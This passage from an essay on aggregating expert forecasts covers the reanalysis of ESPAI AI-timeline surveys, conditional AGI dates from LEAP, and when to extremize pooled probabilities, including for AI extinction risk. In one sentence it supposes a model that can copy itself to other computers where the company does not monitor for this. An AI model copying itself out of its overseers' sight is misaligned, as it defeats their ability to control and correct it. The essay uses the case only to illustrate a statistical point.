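Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI data shows how much these choices matter. It simultaneously replaces gamma curves with flexible curves, takes the median of probabilities instead of the mean, and combines the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) into a single forecast with equal weight on each.

| Analysis | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
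|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and occupations merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Tasks only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The bottom two rows are Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, which puts the 50% date for occupations six years before the published 2116.

Merging alone can't explain the top row. If Adamczewski had merged the questions but kept the mean, the new curve would lie halfway between the two old ones in every year. The tasks curve reaches 50% by 2047, so the merged curve would be at 25% or more by then, but the actual 20% date is 2048. Neither old curve exceeds 80% by 2110, so the merged curve could not reach 80% before then, but the actual 80% date is 2103. The type of curve hardly matters, so the switch to the median must have moved the 20% date later and the 80% date earlier.

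In every question Adamczewski examined, including those about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it. For occupations, most people give very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, and a minority of high answers raises the mean. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. For 2500, a majority is almost certain, but enough people still give low probabilities to hold the mean down. The mean cannot reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents remain near zero, which is how it produces a date as strange as 2843.

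The merged forecast looks more precise than the original ones, with 55 years between its 20% and 80% dates, compared with 79 for tasks alone. This is partly because the median leaves out disagreement, as in the example of the 99 people. Adamczewski therefore also shows the range of individual curves. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Anyone who publishes the median curve should publish this range beside it.

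Switching to the median has the largest effect on the numbers, but Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement and chose it only because it gives the same result in both directions. Adamczewski still considers the mean of probabilities a reasonable option. Adamczewski is more confident in the other changes, with "high" confidence in the flexible curves, "moderate" in merging the questions and "very high" in showing the range of responses.

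The geometric mean of odds can work for dates if the panel gives few extreme answers, though it fails on ESPAI's curves without a cap. Atkinson fitted gamma curves to one set of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and pooled them with this rule. The result was a 10% chance of AGI by 2024, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2104, close to the original pooled forecast.

### One date for tasks and occupations

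Adamczewski's main reason for merging the two questions is to stop readers from picking the date that suits their views. The evidence of selective reporting comes from 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, found on the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations.

Seven articles are a small sample, but a later example also shows what can go wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, leads with 2047 for tasks and then gives 2116 for occupations, explaining that the second estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. But survey respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the explanation makes the 69-year gap look reasonable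 when it is mostly unexplained.

Adamczewski also argues that anyone who objects on principle to merging different wordings should object to the way ESPAI's organisers already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats. The argument has some force, but those two formats are clearly about the same event, and the questions about tasks and occupations may not be.

Merged results can also be read selectively. A forum post about the reanalysis is titled *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. The merged 20% and 50% dates are indeed later than those in the tasks forecast, but the merged 80% date is seven years earlier.

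Following Adamczewski's advice to report two points on the curve would help more, whichever questions the analyst merges. For example, the analyst could write that respondents put the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Reporting a single date can also hide changes between surveys. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved earlier, from 2061 to 2047, while the 10% date moved later, from 2025 to 2027.

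### Dates that depend on a condition

Some surveys ask whether an event will happen before a deadline and then ask when, assuming it does. The second answer is a conditional date, which is always earlier than the unconditional date unless the event is certain to happen before the deadline.

LEAP asked about AGI in this way in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then forecast when this would happen, assuming it did.

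The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will happen. Assuming it does, the experts forecast a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The institute states this condition in the text but not in the heading, where it gives only "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A reader who sees only the heading will conclude that experts think AGI has a 50% chance of happening by 2050.

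To get the overall probability for a year, multiply the two parts:

P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, if before 2100)

| Year | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median falls in about 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies an overall chance of about 40% by that year.

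These overall figures are approximate, and not only because the exact date depends on the shape of the curve between 2050 and 2065. The calculation multiplies pooled answers, and the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Three invented experts show the difference:

| Expert | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
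| 2 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median expert's overall probability is 25%. With other answers, the product of the medians can be too low instead. It is exact if the experts rank in the same order on both parts. That may be roughly true of LEAP, because people who expect AGI early probably also tend to be more confident that it will come this century. If the individual answers are available, it is better to multiply each person's two parts before pooling the results.

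The condition also affects comparisons between surveys. ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI does not assume arrival by any deadline, so it is more comparable to LEAP's overall median, in the late 2050s, than to LEAP's 2050. The match is still loose, because HLMI includes physical tasks and LEAP's AGI does not. ESPAI's date does assume that science continues without major disruption. The survey did not ask how likely that is, so its results alone are not enough to convert 2047 into an unconditional date.

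In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If "probably" means 70%, and a reader sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule out 2027, the reader's overall probability for 2027 should be 56% (0.8 × 0.7).

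## Decide whether to extremize

Every pooling rule described so far gives a result between the lowest and the highest answer, so they all give 80% for the two doctors who ran different tests and both said 80%. Extremizing lets a pooled forecast go further than the answers behind it. It takes four steps:

1. Pool the answers and convert the result to log-odds, L.
2. Choose a starting probability, meaning a sensible forecast before any of the experts' evidence came in, and convert it to log-odds, L₀.
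3. Choose an extremizing factor, d, and calculate L₀ + d(L − L₀).
4. Convert the result back to a probability.

L − L₀ is how far the evidence has moved the average expert. A factor of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, a factor of 2 doubles the distance, and a factor below 1 pulls the forecast back towards the starting probability. Powell, Satopää and colleagues call this last case anti-extremizing in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*. If the starting probability is 50%, L₀ is zero and the formula simplifies to d × L. Many analysts use this short version without mentioning that it assumes a starting probability of 50%.

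For the two doctors, a factor of 2 is exactly right if the errors of their tests are unrelated, because each test then moves the log-odds by the same amount and the two movements add up. The answer still depends on how common the disease was among such patients beforehand:

| Chance before the tests | Each doctor's estimate | Both tests together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 80% | 94.1% |
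| 95% | 80% | 45.7% |

In the last row, each doctor's test lowered the chance from 95% to 80%. Together the tests lower it further, so the right answer is below 80%.

### Why pooled forecasts tend to be too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* why an average of probabilities is usually more accurate when moved closer to 0% or 100%.

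Baron and colleagues' first reason for extremizing is random error near the ends of the scale. Someone whose considered view is 5% can err upwards by a long way but downwards by at most five percentage points. Suppose three people would all say 5% on careful reflection, but one errs upwards by 2 in log-odds and another errs downwards by 2. Their answers are 28%, 5% and 0.7%. The mean is 11.2%, more than double their shared view, while the median and the geometric mean of odds are both still 5%. Baron and colleagues say this distortion does not affect the median or, arguably, the mean of the log-odds.

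The second reason affects all three rules. Forecasters who know they have seen only part of the evidence sensibly stay close to their starting estimates. The group has seen more evidence than any one member, but pooling their forecasts preserves their caution. If a median still needs extremizing, the second reason is the more likely cause, because the first barely affects medians.

Whether to extremize therefore depends on why the respondents differ. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, contrast two explanations. In one, every forecaster estimates the same ideal probability with small random errors, so averaging is the right remedy and extremizing is not justified. In the other, forecasters differ because they have used different information, and an average wastes some of it. In our example, 5.8% is already a good estimate if the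 ten invented respondents differ only through noise in their log-odds, but it is too close to the starting probability if each of them knows something that the other nine do not.

### A theorem about calibrated forecasters

If two or more calibrated forecasters do not always agree, any weighted average that gives some weight to at least two of them is miscalibrated and lies too close to the overall frequency of the event. This is Ranjan and Gneiting's 2010 theorem, which Satopää and Ungar (2015) restate and extend beyond probabilities in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*.

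Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and two doctors each run a separate test that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each doctor gives a probability of 80% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one, so both are calibrated. When they disagree, their average is 50%, which is correct. When both say 80%, the average is 80%, but 94% of those patients have the disease.

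Satopää and Ungar explain this through variance. A calibrated forecaster's answers vary more as the forecaster's information grows. With no information, the forecaster gives every patient the same answer, and with complete information, the forecaster gives only 0% or 100%. A forecast that combined everyone's information would therefore vary at least as much as the best-informed person's, but averaging reduces variance. In the example, the variance of each doctor's forecasts is 0.09 and the variance of their average is 0.06, while a forecast that used both tests properly would have a variance of 0.13. Medians also reduce variance, and Powell and colleagues cite a 2021 extension of the theorem to every rule whose result stays strictly between the lowest and highest answers.

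The theorem gives the direction of the correction but not its size, and it assumes that each forecaster is calibrated. Suppose both doctors overrated their tests and said 94% when each test alone justified 80%. When they agreed, their average would be 94%, which is right given both tests, and extremizing would make it worse. The forecasters' overconfidence can cancel out the caution that averaging adds. Nobody knows whether AI researchers are calibrated about extinction, so we can't decide from the theorem alone whether to extremize their answers.

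### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

The best-known evidence on extremizing comes from the 69 geopolitical questions on which the geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, 2014) also tested a version that pushed the combined forecasts away from 50%, and it had the best Brier score of all the methods compared. Without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds did worse than some of the more complex methods.

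The best factor lay between about 1.16 and 3.92. Pushing away from 50%, the lower factor would turn the 5.8% from the ten-respondent example into 3.8%, and the higher one would turn it into about 1 in 58,000. Individual timidity probably doesn't explain such factors, because participants in a three-year tournament of the same kind were, if anything, about 3% overconfident. More likely, the forecasters had seen different evidence.

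An extremizing factor chosen after seeing the outcomes will always look good. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden looked for one that could be justified in advance. In their model, the analyst picks a pooling rule, and an opponent then decides what each expert knows to make the rule perform as badly as possible. The opponent's choices must satisfy one condition, roughly that each additional expert adds less information the more the others already know. The factor with the best worst-case result rises with the number of experts and approaches √3, or about 1.73.

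In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla applied this factor to the 899 resolved Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts:

| Version of the geometric mean of odds | Starting probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not extremized | none | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Factor of 1.55, chosen to fit these questions | 50% | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Factor close to 1.73, from the theory | 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
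| Factor close to 1.73, from the theory | 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The factor from the theory did practically as well as the tuned one, which is good evidence that the improvement did not come from tuning alone. Changing the starting probability from 50% to 36%, the share of these questions that resolved as "yes", doubled the gain in Brier score. It also reverses the direction of the correction for some questions. For example, a pooled forecast of 40% becomes 33% when the starting probability is 50%, but 43% when it is 36%. Sevilla concedes that using 36% was in a sense cheating, because nobody knew the figure until the questions had resolved, though it seems to have been fairly stable over time.

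These results warrant caution. Neyman and Roughgarden designed their method for estimates of quantities, and Sevilla extended it to log-odds. After reading a draft, Neyman thought the factor should ultimately come from data.

Metaculus users can also see one another's forecasts. A user who has taken the crowd's view into account has less private evidence left to add, which weakens the second of Baron and colleagues' reasons. Finally, by the site's own measure, the crowd's forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident in the period that followed, so a factor that suited the old questions would have been too large for the new ones. When a sceptical forecaster tuned the factor on the latest 100 resolved questions and used it to predict later ones, the results over about 200 questions were almost the same as without extremizing. A factor of 2.5, which some people had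 suggested as a rule of thumb, left the Brier score almost unchanged but worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386.

### Corrections fitted to past forecasts

An analyst who has many resolved questions from the same people can estimate both numbers instead of guessing them. Powell and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the log-odds of the outcome from the log-odds of the pooled forecast. The slope is the factor d, and the intercept is (1 − d)L₀, where L₀ is the starting log-odds. They also add a term for the skew of the answers, which moves the result towards or away from a dissenting minority depending on whether such minorities were right in the past.

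Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that surveys experts on American democracy, publishes forecasts with a correction of this kind. The correction uses past data from Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, which examined 69 bad events that experts had forecast in earlier surveys, such as deadly political violence after an election. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened. Little fitted a flexible curve that converts the experts' median forecast into the frequency of the outcome. The curve lowers 50% to 14% and 70% to 41%, but hardly changes the highest forecasts. It reduced the Brier score (mean squared error) of the medians from 0.17 to 0.10. Little fitted and scored the curve on the same 69 events, so the gain on new events is probably smaller.

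This correction moves 70% across the midpoint rather than towards the nearer end of the scale. A straight line in log-odds through the two published examples has a slope of about 1.7, close to the theoretical √3, but it implies a starting probability of about 93%. No political scientist began by thinking these disasters were that likely. The 93% reflects a pessimism that the experts shared, and extremizing from 50% would not have removed it, because that would have raised the 70% to about 80%.

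In July 2026 Bright Line Watch surveyed 568 political scientists and applied the correction to their forecasts of six events. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the corrected expert forecast gave a 14% chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. Metaculus gave 17%, and three AI forecasting systems gave between 26% and 42%. The experts also estimated what would follow if each event happened. Bright Line Watch suspected that these estimates were too pessimistic as well, but left them uncorrected because it had no past forecasts of that type to measure the error. Forecasts of extinction also lack comparable past forecasts from which to measure their error.

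Developers of AI forecasting systems have tried extremizing too, on the theory that language models hedge towards 50%. The results are mixed:

- Alur and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, averaged ten runs of their system on each of a set of questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability. Extremizing the average from 50% by a factor of √3 improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.
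- Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same factor to a newer system built on GPT-5.1 and tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. The Brier score got slightly worse, going from 0.1517 to 0.1542.
- Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, fitted a correction to the forecasts of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 questions and found no clear overall gain. Preliminary tests on another model, Kimi K2.5, showed small gains.

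Alur and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the correction. Fitting it to other questions in the same set gave a Brier score of 0.1071, barely better than the fixed factor of √3. Fitting it to a different benchmark gave 0.1104, worse than the fixed factor but better than no correction. The best factor was 2.27 for their own system and 1.72 for superforecasters answering the same questions. So a correction fitted to one group of forecasters, or one kind of question, can be wrong for another.

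Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Such tests provide very little evidence about forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event does not happen, moving its forecast from 5.8% to 0.37% improves the Brier score by only 0.003, which larger errors on other questions can easily obscure.

### The starting probability sets the direction

Satopää and Ungar define extremizing as moving a forecast away from the starting probability, which they take to be the event's long-run frequency. In their example, a region gets rain on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, and pooling those signs should raise the forecast above 30%. Extremizing away from 50% would lower it.

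For everyday questions the error from using 50% is often tolerable, because the outcomes are split fairly evenly between "yes" and "no". For rare events it can outweigh every other choice. The ten invented answers have a geometric mean of odds of 5.8%, and extremizing gives the following results:

| Starting probability | d = 1.5 | d = 1.73 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.78% | 0.37% |
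| 10% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| 1% | 13.0% | 18.6% | 26.9% |
| 0.1% | 32.3% | 55.3% | 78.8% |

With a factor of 2, the headline probability of extinction is 0.37% for an analyst who starts from 50% and 26.9% for one who starts from 1%. The second figure is more than 70 times the first, although both analysts used the same answers, pooling rule and factor. Switching from the median to the arithmetic mean changes the headline by a factor of less than four. The direction of the adjustment reverses at a starting probability of 5.8%, because the experts' answers are evidence that extinction is less likely than the analyst thought if the analyst started higher, and more likely if the analyst started lower.

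The same choice affects forecasts of dates. If an analyst extremizes a pooled curve from 50% with a factor of 2, the year in which it reaches 50% doesn't change. The 20% date moves to the year that previously had a probability of 33%, and the 80% date moves to the year that had 67%. The forecast looks more precise, but only because the analyst has assumed that, before any evidence, the event was as likely to have happened by 2030 as by 2100.

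### What starting probability could anyone defend for AI extinction?

The usual default of 50% is hard to justify here. It implies that someone who had heard none of the arguments should think human extinction by a given date as likely as survival. An even split also depends on how the survey divides up the possibilities. ESPAI's question about the long-run impact of human-level AI has five outcomes, so an even split would give "extremely bad" a starting probability of 20%. If the ten answers had been about that outcome, extremizing by a factor of 2 would turn their 5.8% into 1.5% with a starting probability of 20%, compared with 0.37% with a starting probability of 50%.

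Another candidate for the starting probability is the historical record. Humans have survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, which suggests a chance of extinction of about 0.03% per century. Extremizing away from that figure by a factor of 2 turns 5.8% into 92%, and only one of the ten respondents gave a figure anywhere near that. The record is also a poor guide to the risk from advanced AI, which didn't exist in any of those centuries. An analyst could try to adjust for that, but the adjustment would rest on the arguments that the starting probability is supposed to leave out.

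Readers of Sevilla's post suggested two ways to find a better starting point. One is to ask people who are well calibrated but have no special knowledge of the subject, and to treat their pooled answer as the view before the experts' evidence. The nearest available figures for AI extinction by 2100 come from the XPT and its public survey, and they do not agree:

| Source of the starting probability | Start | 5.8% becomes (d = 2) |
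|---|---|---|
| College graduates, answering in percentages | 2% | 15% |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.38% | 49% |
| College graduates, answering in "1 in X" form | 1 in 30 million | 99.999% |

The superforecasters had also spent months reading the experts' arguments, so they had already seen the evidence when they gave their figure. The two answers from college graduates differ enough that changing the question format can move this formula's result from 15% to near-certainty.

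The other suggestion is to start from an earlier forecast of the same question. With ESPAI's 2022 median of 5% as the starting point, the ten answers give 6.6%. This makes some sense for measuring how new answers should change an old estimate. But it assumes the old estimate was sound, and most of what researchers learned between the two rounds was public news rather than private evidence.

Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, show how to estimate the starting probability from the survey itself. Each respondent gives a probability and also guesses the average of everyone else's. Under their assumptions, a respondent whose private evidence points neither way stays at the shared starting probability and expects the others' average to equal it. The analyst therefore fits a straight line that predicts respondents' guesses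 from their own answers, and finds the point where the two are equal. If the line is guess = 2% + 0.6 × own answer, the estimate is 2%/(1 − 0.6), or 5%.

Peker and Wilkening's 910 test tasks included statements that the largest city in a US state is its capital, which many people are inclined to believe because they have heard of the city. Suppose the shared starting probability for one such false statement is 75%, and the average answer is 60%. The private evidence points towards "false", but extremizing from 50% with a factor of 2 raises the forecast to 69%, while extremizing from 75% with the same factor lowers it to 43%. Peker and Wilkening found that their method improved calibration across the tasks.

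The XPT already asked its participants to predict one another's forecasts, so someone could try the method on AI risk. The result would probably be fragile, because many people assume that others think as they do. This brings the slope of the line close to 1, where small errors change the estimate a lot. With an intercept of 0.5%, a slope of 0.9 gives a starting probability of 5%, and a slope of 0.95 gives 10%. The method also assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs, but the two camps in the AI risk debate seem to have started with quite different assumptions about how the world changes.

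None of these starting probabilities is well enough supported to use for a headline figure, so for AI extinction it is safer to publish the pooled figure without extremizing it. Anyone who does extremize should state the starting probability next to the result and show what at least one other defensible starting probability would give. The choice of starting probability matters much less if the extremizing factor is close to 1. With a factor of 1.1, the ten answers give 4.4% from a starting probability of 50% and 6.8% from one of 1%. Whether the factor should be that small depends on how much of their knowledge the experts share.

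## Allow for evidence the experts share

If two doctors both say 80% because they read the same scan, their agreement adds no new evidence, and the combined figure should stay at 80%. The right extremizing factor therefore depends on how much evidence the experts share.

Suppose every expert starts from the same log-odds, L₀. Evidence that all of them have seen moves each expert by s, and evidence that only expert i has seen moves that expert by a further xᵢ. Given the outcome, the private pieces are independent of one another and of the shared evidence. Expert i's log-odds are then

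Lᵢ = L₀ + s + xᵢ

Independent evidence adds up on the log-odds scale. Someone who had seen everything would count the shared evidence once and each private piece once, which gives

L₀ + s + x₁ + … + xₙ = L₀ + s + n·x̄

where x̄ is the average of the private movements. The geometric mean of odds gives only L₀ + s + x̄. It counts the shared evidence in full but only one nth of the private evidence. Let f be the private share of the average movement, x̄/(s + x̄). The full-information answer then lies (1 − f) + nf times as far from L₀ as the average answer does, so the right factor is

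d = 1 + (n − 1)f

For two doctors with separate tests, f is 1 and the factor is 2. For two doctors with the same scan, f is 0 and the factor is 1. The ten invented answers, with a starting probability of 50%, give the following results:

| Private share (f) | Factor (d) | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.8% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.49% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 in 4.8 million |
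| 1 | 10 | about 1 in a trillion |

Even if only a tenth of the evidence is private, the estimate falls by a factor of 12. With a starting probability of 1%, the same share would raise the estimate to 24%, so an analyst has to know both how much evidence the experts share and the starting probability.

### Why the formula fails for large surveys

ESPAI's headline question had 1,321 answers and a median of 5%. If 1% of the average movement came from private evidence, the factor would be 14.2. Extremizing from 50% would then turn the 5% chance of extinction into about 1 in a billion billion. Extremizing from 1% would instead put the chance of survival at about 1 in 150 million.

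No survey of opinion could justify either number. The formula produces them because it assumes each extra respondent brings new, independent evidence. There are far fewer than 1,321 separate bodies of evidence about AI and extinction. If fifty employees of one company have seen the same unreleased model, they should count as one source. To keep the factor for the whole survey at 2 or less, the private share would have to be below 0.08%.

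The spread of the answers is another reason to doubt that private evidence explains the disagreement. If private evidence follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale, and experts weigh it correctly, its variance is twice the average distance it moves them towards the truth. The log-odds of the ten invented answers have a variance of 7.0. If private evidence caused all of that variance, a typical respondent would know something the other nine didn't that was strong enough to multiply or divide the odds by 33. Ten such pieces of evidence together would change the odds by a factor of more than a million billion.

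Most of the disagreement is much more likely to come from noise or from different starting assumptions. Neither is a reason to extremize, because averaging log-odds already reduces noise, and with different starting assumptions there is no single L₀ to move away from.

### Drawing evidence from a limited pool

Forecasts alone do not show how much evidence the experts share. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it land heads. Each puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The combined answer is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so the analyst has to know how they got their evidence.

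Their partial-information model extends this to larger groups. It treats all the evidence as a pool of tiny pieces, some for the event and some against it, and the event happens if the pieces in favour outweigh the others. Each forecaster sees part of the pool and gives the correct probability for that part. Let δ be the fraction of the pool that each forecaster sees, and λ the fraction of one forecaster's evidence that any other forecaster also has. For N forecasters and a starting probability of 50%, the best factor is

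γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N/(1 + (N − 1)λ)

The factor applies to probits, which are similar to log-odds but use a bell curve. The probit of a probability is the point on a standard bell curve that has that much of the curve below it. Averaging the probits of the ten invented answers gives 7.8%, a little above the geometric mean of odds. If each forecaster sees 5% of the pool, the factors are as follows:

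| Overlap (λ) | Factor for 10 people | Ten-respondent example | Factor for 1,321 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 7.8% | 1 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 5.9% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.86 | 0.42% | 2.05 |
| 10% | 5.98 | practically zero | 13.6 |

When experts' evidence overlaps by 50% or more, a survey of 1,321 people needs hardly any more extremizing than a panel of ten. The pool of evidence is assumed to be limited, so additional people mostly see what others have already seen. That assumption is far more realistic for AI surveys than the simple formula, in which every respondent adds new evidence.

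The overlap still has to be estimated. Satopää and colleagues show how to estimate δ and λ from the forecasts themselves. This is possible because well-informed people tend to give answers further from 50%, and people with the same evidence tend to give similar ones. They tested the method on 44 superforecasters' forecasts of 123 geopolitical events, and it had a better Brier score than the averages of probabilities, log-odds or probits.

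This way of estimating overlap is hard to trust for AI risk. The model has no noise, so any disagreement has to come from different evidence. For a survey whose answers run from one in a million to 90%, it would produce a low estimate of shared evidence and therefore heavy extremizing, which would be a serious mistake if the disagreement were really noise.

The model does help explain why, in real tournaments, the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. Satopää and colleagues attribute this to the members' knowledge and close collaboration, which leave little evidence missing from each forecast. They also report that forecasters who rated their own expertise more highly seemed to need less extremizing.

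### When to move a forecast back

Sometimes the average is already too extreme, and the analyst should move it back towards the starting probability. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) work out when to do this. They distinguish the starting information, which the analyst and experts all have, from shared evidence, which every expert has seen but the analyst has not.

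When the experts have only private evidence, each forecast gives some weight to the starting information, so an average of several forecasts counts that information too many times. Extremizing corrects for this. When the experts also have shared evidence, the average counts that too many times as well, and correcting for it moves the forecast in the opposite direction from extremizing.

In one of their examples, two experts start out thinking that every loan default rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so each puts the chance that the next loan will default at 50%. Each then sees the results of two past loans. The first sees two defaults and says 75%, and the second sees one default and says 50%. The average of their forecasts is 62.5%.

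| What the experts saw | All the evidence | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Four different loans | 3 defaults in 4 | 66.7% |
| One loan in common and one each | 2 defaults in 3 | 60% |

If the experts saw four different loans, the analyst should extremize the average. If they had one loan in common, it must have defaulted, because both of the first expert's loans did. The average then counts that default twice, so the analyst should move the average towards 50%.

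In the log-odds model at the start of this section, the factor falls below 1 only if the shared and private evidence point in opposite directions. Suppose shared evidence has moved the ten invented respondents down from 50% by 2.9 in log-odds, and private evidence has moved them back up by an average of 0.1. Their pooled answer is 5.8%. Someone who had all ten pieces of private evidence would move back up by 1.0 and arrive at 13%. This could happen if everyone has read the same reassuring report and each has also seen one small warning sign that the others missed.

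Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on forecasts of loan defaults and faulty used cars. It had the best log score in both tests, though only slightly ahead of an extremized average of log-odds (0.2327 compared with 0.2329 for the loans). It extremized the average about 80% of the time and made it less extreme in the rest. The forecasts came from three machine-learning models, and the weights could be estimated from the outcomes of more than a million loans and about 73,000 car purchases. An analyst with one survey about extinction has no outcomes from which to estimate the weights.

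### A factor for unknown overlap

The worst-case factor of Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) suits an analyst who does not know the overlap. Besides diminishing returns from each extra expert, it assumes that the analyst knows the starting value and that each expert correctly reports the expected value given their own evidence. For k experts, the factor is

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

This gives 1.29 for two experts and 1.625 for ten, not far below the limit of 1.73.

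The formula is a compromise between two extremes. Suppose the quantity to forecast is the sum of ten numbers. If each expert sees a different one of them, the best factor is 10. If all ten numbers are the same and every expert knows it, each expert already has the full answer, and the best factor is 1. An analyst who cannot tell which case applies needs a factor that avoids disastrous forecasts in both.

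Neyman and Roughgarden measure a forecast by how much it reduces the expected squared error compared with reporting the starting value. Their benchmark is the reduction that someone with all the evidence would achieve. For ten experts, copying one at random guarantees 10% of the benchmark, averaging guarantees 18%, and averaging and then extremizing by a factor of 1.625 guarantees 23%. All three would do better than these worst-case figures in most situations.

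The assumption of diminishing returns fails when pieces of evidence are useful only in combination. Suppose two people each see one of two coins, and the question is whether both coins landed the same way up. Each person can only say 50%, but together they know the answer. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* notes that the assumption also fails in Toby Ord's card game. It could fail for AI too, because one engineer might know that a model can copy itself to other computers while another knows that the company doesn't monitor for this, and neither fact is very alarming without the other.

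For the ten invented answers, a factor of 1.625 and a starting probability of 50% give a combined probability of 1.1%. In the log-odds model, that factor corresponds to a private share of about 7%. But that 7% is not an estimate of the experts' actual private share, because the formula for the factor uses only the number of experts. It would give the same factor for ten strangers as for ten people who share an office.

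Neyman suggested in the discussion of Sevilla's post that analysts should probably extremize less when the forecasts are close together, since that suggests the experts share more evidence. This is sensible if experts disagree mainly because they have different evidence. If they disagree mainly because of noise, analysts following the rule would extremize the noisiest surveys the most.

### Asking people to predict one another's answers

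An analyst can also learn about overlap in the evidence by asking each respondent about the event and about how other people will answer. Respondents know that others have seen the shared evidence but not their own private evidence, so their predictions of other people's answers depend more on the shared evidence than their own answers do. The gap between a respondent's own answer and that prediction shows which way the respondent's private evidence points.

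Palley and Soll's method, called pivoting, uses this gap to correct the average. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a simple version that does not require any past forecasts:

corrected estimate = 3 × (average answer) − 2 × (average prediction of others' answers)

Suppose many inspectors estimate the share of faulty parts in a large shipment. They have all seen the same batch of 100 parts, of which 20% were faulty, and each has also checked a separate batch of 100. The true share is 10%, so the separate batches average 10%. Each inspector gives the two batches equal weight, so their average estimate is 15%.

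When inspectors predict the others' answers, they know that everyone saw the batch with 20% faulty parts. They don't know the results of the others' separate batches, so they assume these match their own best estimates, which average 15%. The average prediction is therefore halfway between 20% and 15%, or 17.5%. The corrected estimate is 3 × 15% − 2 × 17.5% = 10%, which is correct.

Adding more inspectors without the second question would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same unrepresentative batch. *Neutral Pivoting* makes the general point that the bias from shared information does not shrink as the crowd grows.

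The correction is exact here only because the shared and separate batches are the same size. If the shared batch had 300 parts, the average answer would be 17.5%, the average prediction 19.4% and the corrected estimate 13.8%. The corrected estimate would be better than the average answer but still too high.

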